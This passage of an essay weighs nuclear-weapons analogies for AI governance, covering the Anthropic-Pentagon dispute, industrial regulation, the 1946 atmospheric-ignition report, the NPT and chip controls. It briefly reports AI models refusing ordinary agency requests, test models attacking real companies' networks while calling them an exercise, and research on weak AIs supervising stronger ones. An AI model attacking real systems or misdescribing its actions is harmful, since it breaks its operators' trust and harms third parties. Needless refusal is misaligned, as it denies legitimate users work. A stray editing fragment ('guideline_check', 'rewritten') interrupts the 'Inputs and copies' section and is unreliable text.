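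1. AI is on course to give whoever controls it power on the scale of nuclear weapons, or greater.
2. Power on that scale limits what even the strongest state can do, whatever international law provides. The United States can bomb Iran, Thompson notes, but not North Korea.
3. A company that keeps the final say over how customers use its models holds some of that power itself, and may come to rival the US military.
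4. No state will tolerate such a rival.
5. The US government will therefore either make the company accept a subordinate position, or destroy it or remove its head.

Thompson does not think today's models are nearly that powerful. He takes the first step of his argument from Amodei, whose view he represents fairly. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) describes a system of millions of AI copies, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most fields, and thinks it could be one or two years away.

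Ben Thompson presents his conclusion as a description of how states behave, not an endorsement. He wrote that the government "would absolutely be incentivized" to destroy a private nuclear power, but that prediction does not show that the government would be right to do so. Nilay Patel, a technology journalist, nonetheless called the passage a case for fascism, while Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations. Thompson does take a side on Anthropic's conduct. In his own summary of the essay, he calls the company's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable".

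The argument also needs a premise about accountability, which is that voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's board. Ben Thompson makes this point in a passage quoted in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, by the economics writer Noah Smith. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, made much the same point in a statement quoted by Common Dreams. Accountability is a good reason for a government to refuse Anthropic's terms and buy from someone else, but a much weaker reason to punish a company that will not sell.

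Thompson's argument also takes Amodei's comparison further than Amodei did. Amodei argued that a hostile state should not get the chips. Western governments restricted sales of machine tools and computers to the Soviet bloc for the same reason during the Cold War, but left the firms that made them in private hands. A government can therefore consider a product too dangerous to sell to an enemy and still treat it as an ordinary product at home.

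### Patel's reply

Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, answered both Aschenbrenner and Ben Thompson in March in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026). He grants that if a private company alone could build nuclear weapons, no government would let it veto their use. He says he would probably have turned down Anthropic's terms in Hegseth's place, because an army can't depend on a supplier that may cut it off. But he objects to the attempt to ruin Anthropic, and gives two reasons why the nuclear comparison cannot justify it.

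Patel first argues that AI is "closer to the process of industrialization itself" than to a self-contained weapon, because it has thousands of uses and a nuclear bomb has only one. Ben Thompson's reasoning, he says, would have entitled governments during industrialisation to seize factories at will, decide how manufacturers did business and ruin owners who would not cooperate. The Industrial Revolution also led to terrible weapons, including aerial bombing, poison gas and eventually the atomic bomb. In his account, free societies responded by banning or regulating those particular uses and leaving industry as a whole alone. He wants the same for AI, with laws against specific destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, and against abuse by governments.

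Patel's second reason is that several companies can supply frontier models. The best evidence for this comes from Hegseth, who said at the meeting on 24 February that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised Anthropic's concerns, according to an account the government did not dispute in court. A buyer with that many alternatives has little need to coerce any one seller.

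The same competition makes a company's refusal less effective. Patel expects other developers to match today's frontier models within 12 months, so a government that wants help with surveillance will eventually find a willing supplier. He values Anthropic's refusal mainly because it helps establish a norm.

Patel also says he would no longer accept private control if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead looked insurmountable. Automated AI research could produce a lead like that. If a rival is six months behind, and the leader's research then runs ten times faster for half a year while the rival's does not, the leader makes five years of progress at the old pace and the rival makes six months. The gap grows from six months to five years. Leading companies have so far tended to catch up with each other, and the rival would probably speed up too.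 But Patel's second reason could quickly stop being true, and a law that relied on it would need a way to respond.

### A factory that makes everything

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, uses a comparison that falls between the bomb and industrialisation. In *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, Derek Thompson (2026) asked him why private firms should be allowed to build AI for profit when Anthropic compares it to nuclear weapons, which US law forbids private companies to build. Clark said AI was like a single factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons at once, and that society has to decide how to govern the factory and which of its products people may have.

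Derek Thompson was not satisfied, and said AI companies compare AI to nuclear weapons when they argue for export controls, government attention and international cooperation. He asked of private ownership, "why does the analogy apply almost everywhere except here"? Clark replied with the example of Anthropic's years of work with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for US warheads, to test its models' knowledge of nuclear technology and keep dangerous knowledge from the public. He said a company should find the areas where its product is too dangerous to release and work with the government to close them off.

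That is a reasonable answer for nuclear weapons, since very few customers need help designing them. It is less convincing for hacking, because defenders need much the same skills as attackers. And if a real factory made both scooters and warheads, no government would let its owner decide alone what to do with the warheads. The government would at least want its own people checking what left the factory.

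Clark's image of a factory that can make everything also differs from Patel's image of industrialisation, because such a factory might have only one owner, while industrialisation spread across many thousands. The more kinds of work one company's model can do, the more the rest of society depends on that company. The generality that Patel offers as a reason not to treat AI like a bomb is therefore also a reason to worry about private control, even if nobody ever uses the model as a weapon.

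### How industrial countries regulated industry

Patel's first reason depends on the historical claims that free societies left industry in private hands and that they dealt with its dangers by restricting particular uses. The first claim holds up much better than the second.

Britain regulated how factories worked while it was industrialising. The Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, limited the hours of older children, and created inspectors who could enter the mills. An 1844 act required owners to fence off dangerous machinery. Rules about how cloth was used could not have protected those children. But the owners kept their mills and the laws did not concern weapons, so they do little to weaken Patel's argument.

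The steam boiler is a harder case for him, because steam was a general-purpose technology, as AI may be. Boilers on American riverboats kept exploding, and Congress passed a weak inspection law in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. Under the second law, inspectors tested the boilers of passenger steamers with water under pressure and set limits on how hard crews could run them, and engineers and pilots needed licences. A law against harming passengers would have achieved very little, since no captain wanted to harm them, so Congress had to regulate the boilers themselves before they hurt anyone.

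Explosives are the kind of product Patel has in mind, an industrial good that people can turn into a weapon. Quarries, mines and railway builders needed them, but Britain's Explosives Act of 1875 still required licences for the places that made and stored them. Parliament added a tougher law against criminal use only in 1883, after Irish republicans had begun bombing British cities. Britain therefore licensed manufacture and storage before it toughened the law on use, which is nearly the reverse of Patel's account.

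The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, forbids governments to hold any toxic chemical for use as a weapon. The countries that wrote it backed this restriction on use with other controls. They listed the chemicals that worried them most, required declarations from plants that handle more than set amounts, and agreed to let international inspectors into civilian factories. Chlorine, which Fritz Haber helped turn into a weapon at Ypres, is on none of the lists, so its control depends mostly on the ban itself. Patel cites chemical weapons as a success for restrictions on use, but they are at least as much a success for inspection.

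His account fails most clearly on nuclear weapons, which he also includes among the products of industrialisation. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new government commission ownership of all fissile material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also ruled out patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons. Private firms could run the plants only as contractors. Congress let companies own reactors under licence in 1954 and fissile material in 1964. So a free society did take over an industry in peacetime because of a weapon. But the industry was narrow and had almost no civilian customers in 1946. DuPont and the Manhattan Project's other contractors remained private companies, and nobody proposed to nationalise the chemical industry. A monopoly over frontier AI would affect far more of the economy.

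Governments have gone further in wartime. Under the Munitions of War Act of 1915, British ministers could place private factories under state control, limit their profits and restrict their workers' freedom to leave. In February 1942 the US government halted production of civilian cars, and the carmakers turned to tanks, trucks and aircraft. These powers come close to what Patel says free societies never claimed, but they were temporary and had limits. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress.

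The wartime exception still matters. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April 2026 the Washington appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's designation during the case. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

Patel is therefore right that industrial countries generally did not take over industry because it could make weapons, though they made exceptions for fissile material and for war. But they regulated machines, materials and workplaces as well as uses. Comparing AI to industrialisation therefore gives little support to Ben Thompson's binary choice, but it justifies considerably more regulation than Patel proposes.

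### End-use rules against criminals

Hacking is already illegal in most countries, whether or not the hacker uses AI, and Patel's rule would build on that. The rule would not restrict honest users or require an inspector inside an AI company. It would work best when the police can find offenders and each offence does limited damage.

AI makes both conditions harder to meet. Suppose a law deters 99 of every 100 people who would otherwise attack a hospital's network. If 100 such people have the skill to do it, one will still attack. If AI gives the same skill to 10,000, 100 will, even though the law deters the same share. A prison sentence would also do little to repair the harm from a crime such as releasing an engineered disease.

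Input controls act earlier than bans on misuse and don't require knowing anyone's intentions. A restriction on chips can also affect people abroad whom no American court could try. But it burdens honest buyers along with criminals, and it may not last. By Patel's estimate, a given level of AI ability becomes ten times cheaper every year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 million in computing today would cost $1 million in two years, which a criminal gang might be able to afford. A limit on chips can provide time to repair software or prepare vaccines, but it is not a permanent barrier. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a ban on misuse may be one of the few controls left.

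### End-use rules against governments

A government that breaks an end-use rule is also responsible for enforcing it, and often it doesn't need to break one. Amodei argued in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that American agencies can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. The law developed before machines could assemble all these records into a picture of each person's life. A promise to use AI only for lawful purposes offers little protection if mass surveillance is partly lawful.

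Monitoring every surveillance camera used to be too expensive. Patel estimates that the United States has 100 million of them. If a model looked at one frame from each every ten seconds, it would process about 315 trillion frames a year. At 1,000 tokens (the units in which companies price AI work) per frame and ten cents per million tokens, this would cost a little over $30 billion. With prices falling tenfold a year, it would cost about $300 million two years later. The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting the video, which could be large, but the cost of analysing it would no longer be much of an obstacle.

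Anthropic's two limits were end-use rules, written into a contract because Congress had not made them law. They were weak because, as the US District Court for the Northern District of California found, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with its models. The court also noted that the government had dropped its main claim, that the company could tamper with Claude after delivery.

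The appeals court was more worried about a model failing during an operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A model can refuse work because of its training, even when its developer has no access to it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had an ordinary customer's problem with a supplier in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude turned down some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners adapted the service for the agency.

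The two limits also rest on different reasons. Amodei objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He says fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for them. The weapons limit therefore resembles the maximum pressure stamped on a boiler. A maker that knows where its product fails has good reason to state the limit, and better tests could one day raise it. The surveillance limit is a political decision better left to legislators. Gruber rightly complains that Congress was absent from the dispute. It could have settled what the military may do instead of leaving the matter to Hegseth or Amodei.

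### End-use rules when nobody intends the harm

End-use rules are weakest when a system causes harm that nobody asked for. The AI models that entered real companies' networks during the 2026 tests did things that would be crimes if a person did them on purpose, but the testers had not meant to attack those companies. Under a ban on deliberate attacks, prosecutors would have nobody obvious to charge.

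Lawmakers could make developers pay for such damage whatever they intended. Courts have long treated some dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, roughly this way. Liability gives a company a reason to take care, and it does not require a regulator to understand the technology. But companies pay only after the damage is done, and they can't pay more than their assets and insurance cover.

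Boiler inspection is a better model here than the ban on chemical weapons, because steamboat captains did not want their boilers to explode, just as AI developers do not want their models to break out of a test. Legislators would need to set rules for how companies test, contain and supervise their systems before anything goes wrong. Patel's comparison with industrialisation supports such rules, although his proposal does not include them.

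### Patel's fear of political abuse

Patel wants so little regulation because of a serious concern that officials could abuse it. Anthropic has written that, at the highest levels of risk, AI may need to be regulated more like nuclear energy or finance than like software today. Patel fears that an agency with such powers would hand a would-be despot "a fully loaded bazooka". Terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk" can mean almost anything. Officials could call a model manipulative because it criticises the president's tariffs, or an autonomy risk because its developer trained it to refuse illegal orders.

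The dispute with Anthropic gives him evidence. Hegseth threatened the supply chain designation and also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. Amodei pointed out that the first threat implied Claude was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential to national security.

But Congress had written neither law for AI companies. Officials used broad powers they already had, so the lack of a law on AI did not protect Anthropic. A statute with a definition and a procedure helped the company in San Francisco. The district court found that Anthropic did not meet the definition of a supply chain risk, and the government conceded that it had skipped required steps. In Washington, under a different statute, the judges left more to the secretary's judgement and the company lost. The danger comes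 less from the amount of regulation than from how much an official can decide alone. A narrow law with measurable requirements, an agency the president can't easily direct, and a right of appeal could leave less room for abuse than the present arrangement.

Patel's own proposal doesn't avoid the problem, because someone would have to decide what counts as a cyberattack or as mass surveillance. He notes that American intelligence agencies once read the word "relevant" in a statute broadly enough to collect phone records in bulk. He concedes that some regulation is probably unavoidable and could help competing companies take costly precautions that none would take alone, but he says he doesn't know how to design it safely.

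The fear of abuse is strongest where the requirements are vague. A boiler inspector could read a gauge, and a steamboat owner who had offended local politicians could cite the same reading in his defence. No equivalent measure exists for catastrophic risk from AI. Until one exists, legislators have more to gain from duties that outsiders can check, such as reporting serious incidents and running hacking tests on isolated networks, than from a general power to forbid dangerous models.

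## Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

Nobody can build an atomic bomb without kilograms of uranium-235 or plutonium, so nuclear inspectors can weigh the metal, much as boiler inspectors could read a gauge. Whether governments could control AI in a similar way depends on several features of the technology, and a similarity to nuclear weapons in one doesn't make up for an important difference in another.

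| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI models | What follows for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce inputs | Fissile material in every bomb | Very many advanced chips to train a model, few to run it | Limits on chips can delay a new developer but can't recall a finished model |
| Copying | Each bomb needs as much material as the last | A copy takes hours | Security before release matters most |
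| Detection | Tests leave traces, though plants can stay hidden | Large data centres are visible, but their work is not | Inspectors would have to go inside |
| Range of uses | Weapons, electricity, some medicine | Most kinds of mental work | Broad bans cost far more |
| Speed of harm | Minutes, then years of after-effects | Anything from minutes to decades | No single warning system fits |
| Who decides | Heads of government | Mostly company executives | Rules have to bind private firms |

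### Inputs and copies

text's absence of one, so none needs fixing.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, see one similarity that helps anyone hoping to control AI, which is that both technologies need physical inputs that few countries can produce. The United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, reject even this similarity. They accept that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the best chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But they expect Chinese firms to catch up eventually, and they point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

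Distinguishing between training a model and running it resolves part of the disagreement. Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each drawing about 1.4 kilowatts once cooling and other equipment are included. The site needs 140 megawatts, roughly as much as 115,000 American homes. Few organisations can build such a site, and a smuggler with a few hundred chips has far too few. But if the finished model has a trillion one-byte weights, it takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A single server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, just enough to hold it. Copying the model over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take a little over two hours.

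Chips are more like the separation plants at Oak Ridge than like enriched uranium. A developer needs chips to make an AI model, but they don't become part of it, whereas a second Hiroshima bomb would have needed another 64 kilograms of enriched uranium. Physics also sets a minimum amount of fissile material for a bomb. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute needed for a given AI ability, and the amount required has been falling for years.

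### What outsiders can see

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan. Over the following days and weeks, American and British weather aircraft fitted with paper filters collected radioactive samples, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. Some senior officials in Washington still didn't believe it, or didn't want to, until they saw more intelligence. The first superintelligent AI would produce no fallout to detect, so rivals might not know that a developer had built it, and the developer's own staff might take some time to agree that they had.

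Detection was never perfect for nuclear weapons either. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while international inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. Inspectors had a chance of catching such programmes because a reactor or an enrichment plant is hard to explain away once found.

A large data centre is easy to find from satellite pictures and the electricity grid, but finding it doesn't reveal whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. METR could measure the speed-up at Anthropic only because the company gave it access to staff and internal data. An AI treaty would need similar access in rival countries, where companies and governments would both fear espionage.

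### Many uses, and harm at different speeds

Klyman and Piliero think nuclear technology was easier to control because a clear line separates its peaceful and military uses. Power stations commonly run on uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, whereas weapons designers want about 90 per cent. Nearly 50 countries have nuclear agreements with the United States that aim to keep their use of the technology peaceful. AI has no such line, since a model that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

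The line between civilian and military enrichment is less sharp than some comparisons with AI suggest. Most of the work comes at the beginning, when there is the most uranium-238 to remove, so enriching uranium to 4 per cent for reactor fuel takes roughly two thirds of the effort needed to reach 90 per cent for a bomb. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel and its own centrifuges therefore has only about a third of the enrichment work left to do. Even so, governments could agree on a percentage and inspectors could measure it, whereas nobody has found a number that separates safe AI models from dangerous ones.

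Because AI has a wider range of uses than nuclear technology, restricting it would also do more economic harm, as Patel's comparison with industrialisation implies. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, so the world could limit who enriched uranium without holding back most industries. They conclude that AI "is not itself a weapon". AI's many harmless uses are a good reason to avoid broad bans, but it could still have a use as harmful as a nuclear bomb.

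In Foreign Policy in March, by contrast, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) argued that people compare AI to the Industrial Revolution or electrification by reflex, and should consider it alongside nuclear weapons. He cites systemic risks, the need for coordination, and early years of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. The brinkmanship does fit the nuclear age better than the industrial one. Speculation and weak institutions fit both, so they can't show that the nuclear comparison is better. In the 1840s, British investors lost fortunes on railway shares while Parliament approved far more lines than anyone could build. Chakravorti's argument is stronger as a warning that some countries might treat AI as a contest they must not lose.

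A nuclear missile can reach another continent in about half an hour. Some AI attacks on computer networks could be as quick, but many of the expected harms would build up over years. Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), prefer a comparison with nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and harvests fail far from any explosion. According to CISAC's *Today's AI Threat*, a Stanford summary of their article, they think AI's disruption of information and politics is more like these uncertain chains of effects than a sudden war. They fear that the usual comparison encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race more dangerous.

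Comparing AI to nuclear winter is at least as serious as comparing it to the explosions themselves. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that famine after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, far more than the explosions would. If AI's harms spread in a similar way, they could be very large without any single event like the bombing of Hiroshima. Governments would then have to act without the shock that helped to start nuclear diplomacy.

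### Who gives the order

The American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Gibbons compares this sole authority with the position of Sam Altman or Dario Amodei, who can decide to release a model that may eventually harm millions of people. The harm from AI would come later, through other people's misuse, but in both cases one person carries an enormous responsibility. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans dislike the current policy, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch.

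This comparison supports tighter rules for releasing AI models than for launching nuclear weapons. The usual defence of giving a president sole authority to launch is that there may be only minutes before enemy missiles land. No company faces a deadline like that when it releases a model, so getting a second opinion would do it little harm beyond a delay and perhaps some lost sales.

A second opinion inside one company would not be enough, however. If five companies could each release a dangerous model, and each independently had a 10 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one release would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. Requiring two people to agree on a launch makes it less likely, but every additional company with a frontier model means another person who can release one. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments.

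Gibbons thinks analysts have also neglected safety when making the comparison. Guards, locks and procedures can do a great deal to make a warhead safe because it has no aims of its own. As the Modern War Institute points out, nuclear security essentially means controlling people, while AI safety also means controlling a system that might outwit its makers. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with such threats, and a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project would give it less.

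### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The Manhattan Project's physicists could calculate whether their work might end the world. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, and that the energy released would fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe soon found reasons to think this impossible, and Emil Konopinski later worked on the problem at Los Alamos. Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report dated August 1946.

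They treated it as a question of energy gained and lost. A nitrogen nucleus has seven protons, so two of them repel each other strongly and can fuse only if they collide at very high speed, which means at a very high temperature. Any energy from fusion heats the surrounding electrons. Fast electrons give off radiation when they pass close to nuclei, and that radiation escapes and cools the hot region. If *G* is the rate at which fusion adds energy at temperature *T*, and *L* is the rate at which radiation removes it, the physicists needed to know the safety factor

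*S*(*T*) = *L*(*T*) / *G*(*T*).

If *S* is greater than 1 at every temperature, any fire in the air goes out, however it started.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react at those energies, so the physicists assumed a rate far higher than they thought likely. Even at that rate, energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their summary that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

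Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) describes the safety factor as large, which is right for any real bomb, but the margin was smaller in the worst case. The factor fell as the temperature rose, reaching a low of about 1.6 a little above 116 billion degrees, a result the physicists called disquieting. An exploding fission bomb reaches about 100 million degrees, roughly a thousandth of that. To heat enough air to 116 billion degrees, a bomb would have needed a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres, equal to a ball about 12 metres across. The Trinity device was about 1.5 metres across. Even in a giant bomb, hot electrons would lose further energy by colliding with particles of light, an effect called Compton scattering that the main calculation had left out.

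The report concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but called further work "highly desirable" because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. It is dated thirteen months after the Trinity test. The physicists had convinced each other before July 1945, but others could check a formal version only after the test.

A sound-looking calculation can also leave something out, as the forecast for the 1954 hydrogen bomb test did with one kind of lithium. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg showed in 2010 how to allow for this kind of mistake. The chance of disaster is

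P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

An argument may rule out disaster if it is sound. But if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall risk is one in a million. Nobody can honestly claim a lower risk than their confidence in the argument allows.

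People often quote a different figure for the atomic bomb, about three in a million. It comes from the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed the physicist Arthur Compton and reported in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the world had been higher than that. The figure was at most the limit he would accept, though many later accounts treated it as the result of a calculation. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. Hackaday traces a revival in the 1970s of the fear that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere to an essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. By then the nuclear powers had exploded hydrogen bombs in the open air that were thousands of times as powerful as the Trinity device, and the atmosphere had not ignited.

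### Why nobody can do the same for AI

The physicists feared one event, and they knew it had to obey the laws of energy. An AI catastrophe could happen through an engineered disease, a cyberattack, a war or a system that escaped human control. There is no known condition that all these paths would have to meet, in the way that a fire has to gain more energy than it loses to keep burning.

The physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere could make pessimistic assumptions and still get a reassuring answer. By contrast, if an analyst assumes that an AI system is extremely capable, wants to kill everyone and meets no effective resistance, those assumptions already imply disaster. A more reassuring answer requires less pessimistic assumptions about what the system wants and how people would respond, and both are in dispute. Unlike nitrogen, an AI system may also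 behave differently if it mistakes a real situation for a simulated one. Claude Mythos 5 attacked real companies while describing them as part of an exercise, so a measurement in one setting may be wrong for another.

Some researchers have tried to measure part of the problem. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, has called on AI companies to calculate a "Compton constant", the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. In 2025 he and his colleagues modelled how well a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one, using four games in place of real supervision. With a fixed gap in ability, the weaker system succeeded in about 52 per cent of cases in a debate game but in only 9 to 14 per cent in the other three. These results are useful, but turning them into the probability of a catastrophe would require knowing how large the real gap will be and how closely real supervision resembles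 the games.

Philosophers have tried a less technical approach, listing the ways humanity might survive and estimating how likely each is to fail. For example, AI may never become powerful enough to be dangerous, people may ban it in time, powerful systems may have harmless goals, or people may detect and disable the dangerous ones. If each of these four has a 50 per cent chance of failing after the earlier ones have failed, the risk of extinction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent. The risk is 66 per cent if each chance of failure is 90 per cent, and less than 0.2 per cent if each is 20 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on guesses about these chances.

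Published estimates are therefore personal judgements. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports one from a safety researcher at Anthropic, who put the risk over the next ten years at more than 10 per cent. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he joined the advisory panel of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, announced right after winning a Fields Medal that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. He hopes that mathematicians can give the subject a better theoretical foundation.

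Gowers argues that if mathematicians working on AI reduced the chance of extinction by 0.1 per cent, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That is a good reason to fund their work, but it doesn't show how large the danger is. These mathematicians are still looking for a way to state their question, whereas in 1942 a few physicists could settle theirs by finding the right argument.

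### Two plans for international control

Defenders of the nuclear comparison also value it as a record of how governments tried to manage the bomb. *National Insecurity of AI* (Allison, 2024) calls nuclear weapons the most recent case in which scientists and strategists had to manage a technology that gave governments the power to kill millions. The first serious attempt to do so came in early 1946, when a board led by David Lilienthal, the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, advised a State Department committee under Dean Acheson. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, supplied many of the board's ideas.

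The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected a system that relied on inspection alone. If each country could mine uranium and run its own plants, inspectors would have to work out what every government intended, and governments would have strong reasons to mislead them. The report proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants, while countries carried out safer activities under licence. Any enrichment plant run by a country would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, it would alert the other countries, which would have perhaps a year before it could build bombs.

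President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the United Nations. The plan Baruch presented on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no great power could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the system was working. Manuel, in *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, calls the American offer "unprecedented and noble". The Soviet government saw it as a demand to open its mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans kept their weapons.

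Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a proposal to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons first and discuss control afterwards. Under his proposal, the United States would have disarmed without knowing whether anyone else was building bombs. Each side wanted the other to take the first big risk. In July, during the talks, the American navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini. On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then failed in the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto.

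Baruch's additions probably made agreement harder, but the original plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, and the first Soviet reactor started up five days before the December vote. Fehner and Gosling's explanation that the Soviet Union wanted its own weapons therefore fits the dates better than the idea that Baruch's terms led it to reject the plan.

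A similar plan for AI might put the largest data centres under an international authority. The plan would face the same dispute over who takes the first risk, since the leading country would have to open its best laboratories to inspectors while others might be working in secret. It would also be harder to justify to citizens, because people now use the same data centres to write software and run hospitals, whereas hardly anyone in 1946 had a civilian use for an enrichment plant.

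The 1946 board also relied on the hope that fissile material could be "denatured", making it safe to hand out for power stations and hard to turn back into bomb material. Diluting uranium-235 with uranium-238 does this fairly well, but no comparable method makes plutonium useless for bombs. Training an AI model to refuse dangerous requests and then publishing its weights is a similar idea, but Klyman and Piliero note that such safeguards are cheap and easy to remove.

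### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments eventually settled for more limited controls. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries did not divert it to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons followed in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It recognises as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a device before 1967. They agreed not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

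Nuclear inspectors can work with definite quantities. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimates that a country would need roughly 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, for a first bomb, and it tries to detect a loss of that size in time for other governments to react. After Iraq's secret nuclear programme was discovered, many countries accepted a stronger agreement, adopted in 1997, that lets inspectors visit places a government has not declared.

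The treaty has done much better at limiting the number of nuclear powers than at disarming them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty by 1975, and in 2026 there are nine. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea left in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them and joined. The treaty isn't the only reason there are so few nuclear powers. American protection persuaded countries such as West Germany and Japan that they didn't need a bomb, and other countries found one too expensive.

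The number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to around 12,000, mostly through agreements between Washington and Moscow. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that those painstaking agreements have collapsed. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals with no new restraints in place.

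Governments have also used force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States and Israel struck Iran in June 2025 and again in February 2026. *The AI Industry's Moment of Gloom, Doom, and Profit (2026)* points out that the two countries justified the second attack as preventing a nuclear weapon while the US military was using Claude for intelligence assessments. A country considering an "IAEA for AI" should count such wars among the drawbacks of the nuclear system, along with the expense of inspections.

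Horowitz and Kahn call the nuclear nonproliferation system an export cartel, a group of suppliers that controls something nobody else can get without them. They think this can't work for AI because AI has no equivalent of plutonium. Their argument leaves out half of the bargain, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty also offered reactors and know-how to countries that gave up the bomb. Leading AI countries could similarly offer access to their best models to countries that agreed not to train their own. But a supplier could cut off access overnight, and if the Pentagon objects to relying on Anthropic, a foreign government would be at least as wary of relying on an American company.

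Horowitz and Kahn make a stronger objection when they point out that AI becomes more useful by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't. Even a crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner. The drafters of the nuclear treaty could sort countries by whether they had exploded a device before a certain date, but the drafters of an AI treaty would have no such event to use. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might create a sharp divide by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, though by then a treaty might be too late.

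### What chip controls can buy

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. These restrictions are the closest AI equivalent to controls on fissile material. Horowitz and Kahn mainly object that such controls give buyers a reason to find substitutes. For example, a Chinese chipmaker with worse products gains customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. On this view, the controls give the United States time before competitors catch up, and how it uses that time matters most.

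A simple model gives an idea of how long the window might be. Suppose a rival has a fraction *f* of the leader's computing power, and the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of *k* each year. The rival reaches the leader's present ability after

log(1/*f*) / log(*k*) years.

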